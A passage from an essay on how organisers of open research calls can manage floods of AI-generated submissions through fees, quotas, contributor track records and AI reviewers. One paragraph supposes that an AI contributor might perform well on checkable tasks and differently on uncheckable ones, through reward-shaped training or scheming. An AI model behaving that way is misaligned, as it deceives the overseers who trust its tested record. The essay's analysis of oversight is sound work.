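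Achim finds that a flat fee affects who submits but doesn't help an editor distinguish among those who do. To do that, the fee must rise with the scope of the submission. In Achim's example with two types of researcher, such a fee can fully restore the outcome an all-knowing editor would achieve. Real fees are mostly flat. In a survey of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6% charged a submission fee, and the median was $143. For an open call overwhelmed by weak essays, keeping some of them out may be enough.

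A fee also keeps out people with little money, and an open call is supposed to reach people the usual institutions miss. Refunds only partly solve this problem, because a newcomer may badly misjudge the chance of acceptance and be unable to risk the fee.

A quota makes authors choose what to submit without charging them. Someone with ten AI-written drafts, one of them good, might submit all ten, so that p is 10%. With a limit of two, p could rise to 50%, but only if the author can tell which draft is good. Otherwise p stays at 10% and the organisers get fewer drafts, both good and bad. Authors may be poor judges of their own conceptual work, so a quota would probably do more to save the organisers time than to raise p.

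Quotas are spreading anyway. Hullman reports that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days, but by June 2026 was receiving that many every 19 days and had decided to limit submissions per author. She also describes a "review death spiral", in which overworked reviewers make more random decisions, which gives authors more reason to submit weak papers in the hope of acceptance. In the example above, if the weak author's chance of acceptance rises from 5% to 15%, the expected gain triples. A quota can slow this spiral, though it is too early to tell how well arXiv's limit works. A project that accepts anonymous work would also need a way to stop people from opening several accounts.

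### Judging the contributor

Organisers can also judge a piece of work by what they know about its origin. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory might still trust it because competent physicists wrote it carefully. Most judgements combine the two, and Carlsmith thinks the process matters more as people become less able to judge the output.

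Considering authors' records could save a lot of checking time. Suppose half of the essays from authors with a good record are good, compared with 2% of those from unknown authors. With the same six-hour check, reviewers would spend about 13 hours for each good essay they accept from the first group and 333 hours for each one from the second. BOINC similarly repeats fewer calculations for reliable computers, and Inspect Evals now accepts pull requests only from people it has approved.

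A rule like that would end an open call unless strangers could build a track record. They could start with work that is easier to check, such as repeating an experiment or finding a flaw in a published essay, which its author then confirms. But someone who is good at finding flaws may still have no good ideas. AI also makes track records less informative, because a person who built one through careful work can then start submitting AI output without reading it. The paid survey participants whom Xu and Malkin studied all had excellent approval rates, but many probably used AI.

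When the contributor is an AI system, organisers can judge it by its training and past behaviour instead of a contributor's record. They can test one model on thousands of tasks with known answers, which they could never do with a volunteer, and the result applies to every copy of that model. They could also look for signs of deception in its internal activity. But a model could perform well on every task that people can check and behave differently on the ones they can't, either because its training rewarded only performance on checkable tasks or because it is scheming.

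### Will checking get cheaper as quickly as production?

All of these measures could be temporary if AI can soon review contributions as easily as it writes them. This is already partly true where a specification exists. AI writes formal proofs that Lean checks, and Stenberg notes that producing a working demonstration of a bug, once a difficult part of a reporter's job, now takes "just a prompt or two". With a demonstration, maintainers can confirm the bug much more quickly.

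Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, for two reasons. People who profit from weak papers can keep using worse systems as long as the results get past review. And an improvement in AI lets one author produce many more papers, whereas somebody has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. The second reason seems weaker, because an organiser can run thousands of copies of an AI reviewer at once. But people must still decide whether to believe the AI reviewer, and their time is harder to increase.

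Checking has to become more accurate as well as faster. When p fell from 20% to 2% in the example, the organisers needed a check that was ten times faster to spend the same time per good essay. To keep the same share of good work, they also needed a check that accepted bad essays about a twelfth as often. An AI reviewer ten times faster but no more accurate would leave them with a collection in which 73% of the essays were bad.

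Curl's maintainers eventually determine what each reported fault can do, so people can find out how accurate an AI system's reports are. Nobody can check accuracy this way for most conceptual alignment research. An AI reviewer could take a minute to judge an essay on how future systems might deceive their developers, which would cut the hours spent on review almost to zero, but the organisers wouldn't know how often it was wrong. A test with planted flaws, like the one Leike described, would cover only the kinds of flaw people already know about, and waiting to see which arguments hold up may take longer than the organisers have.
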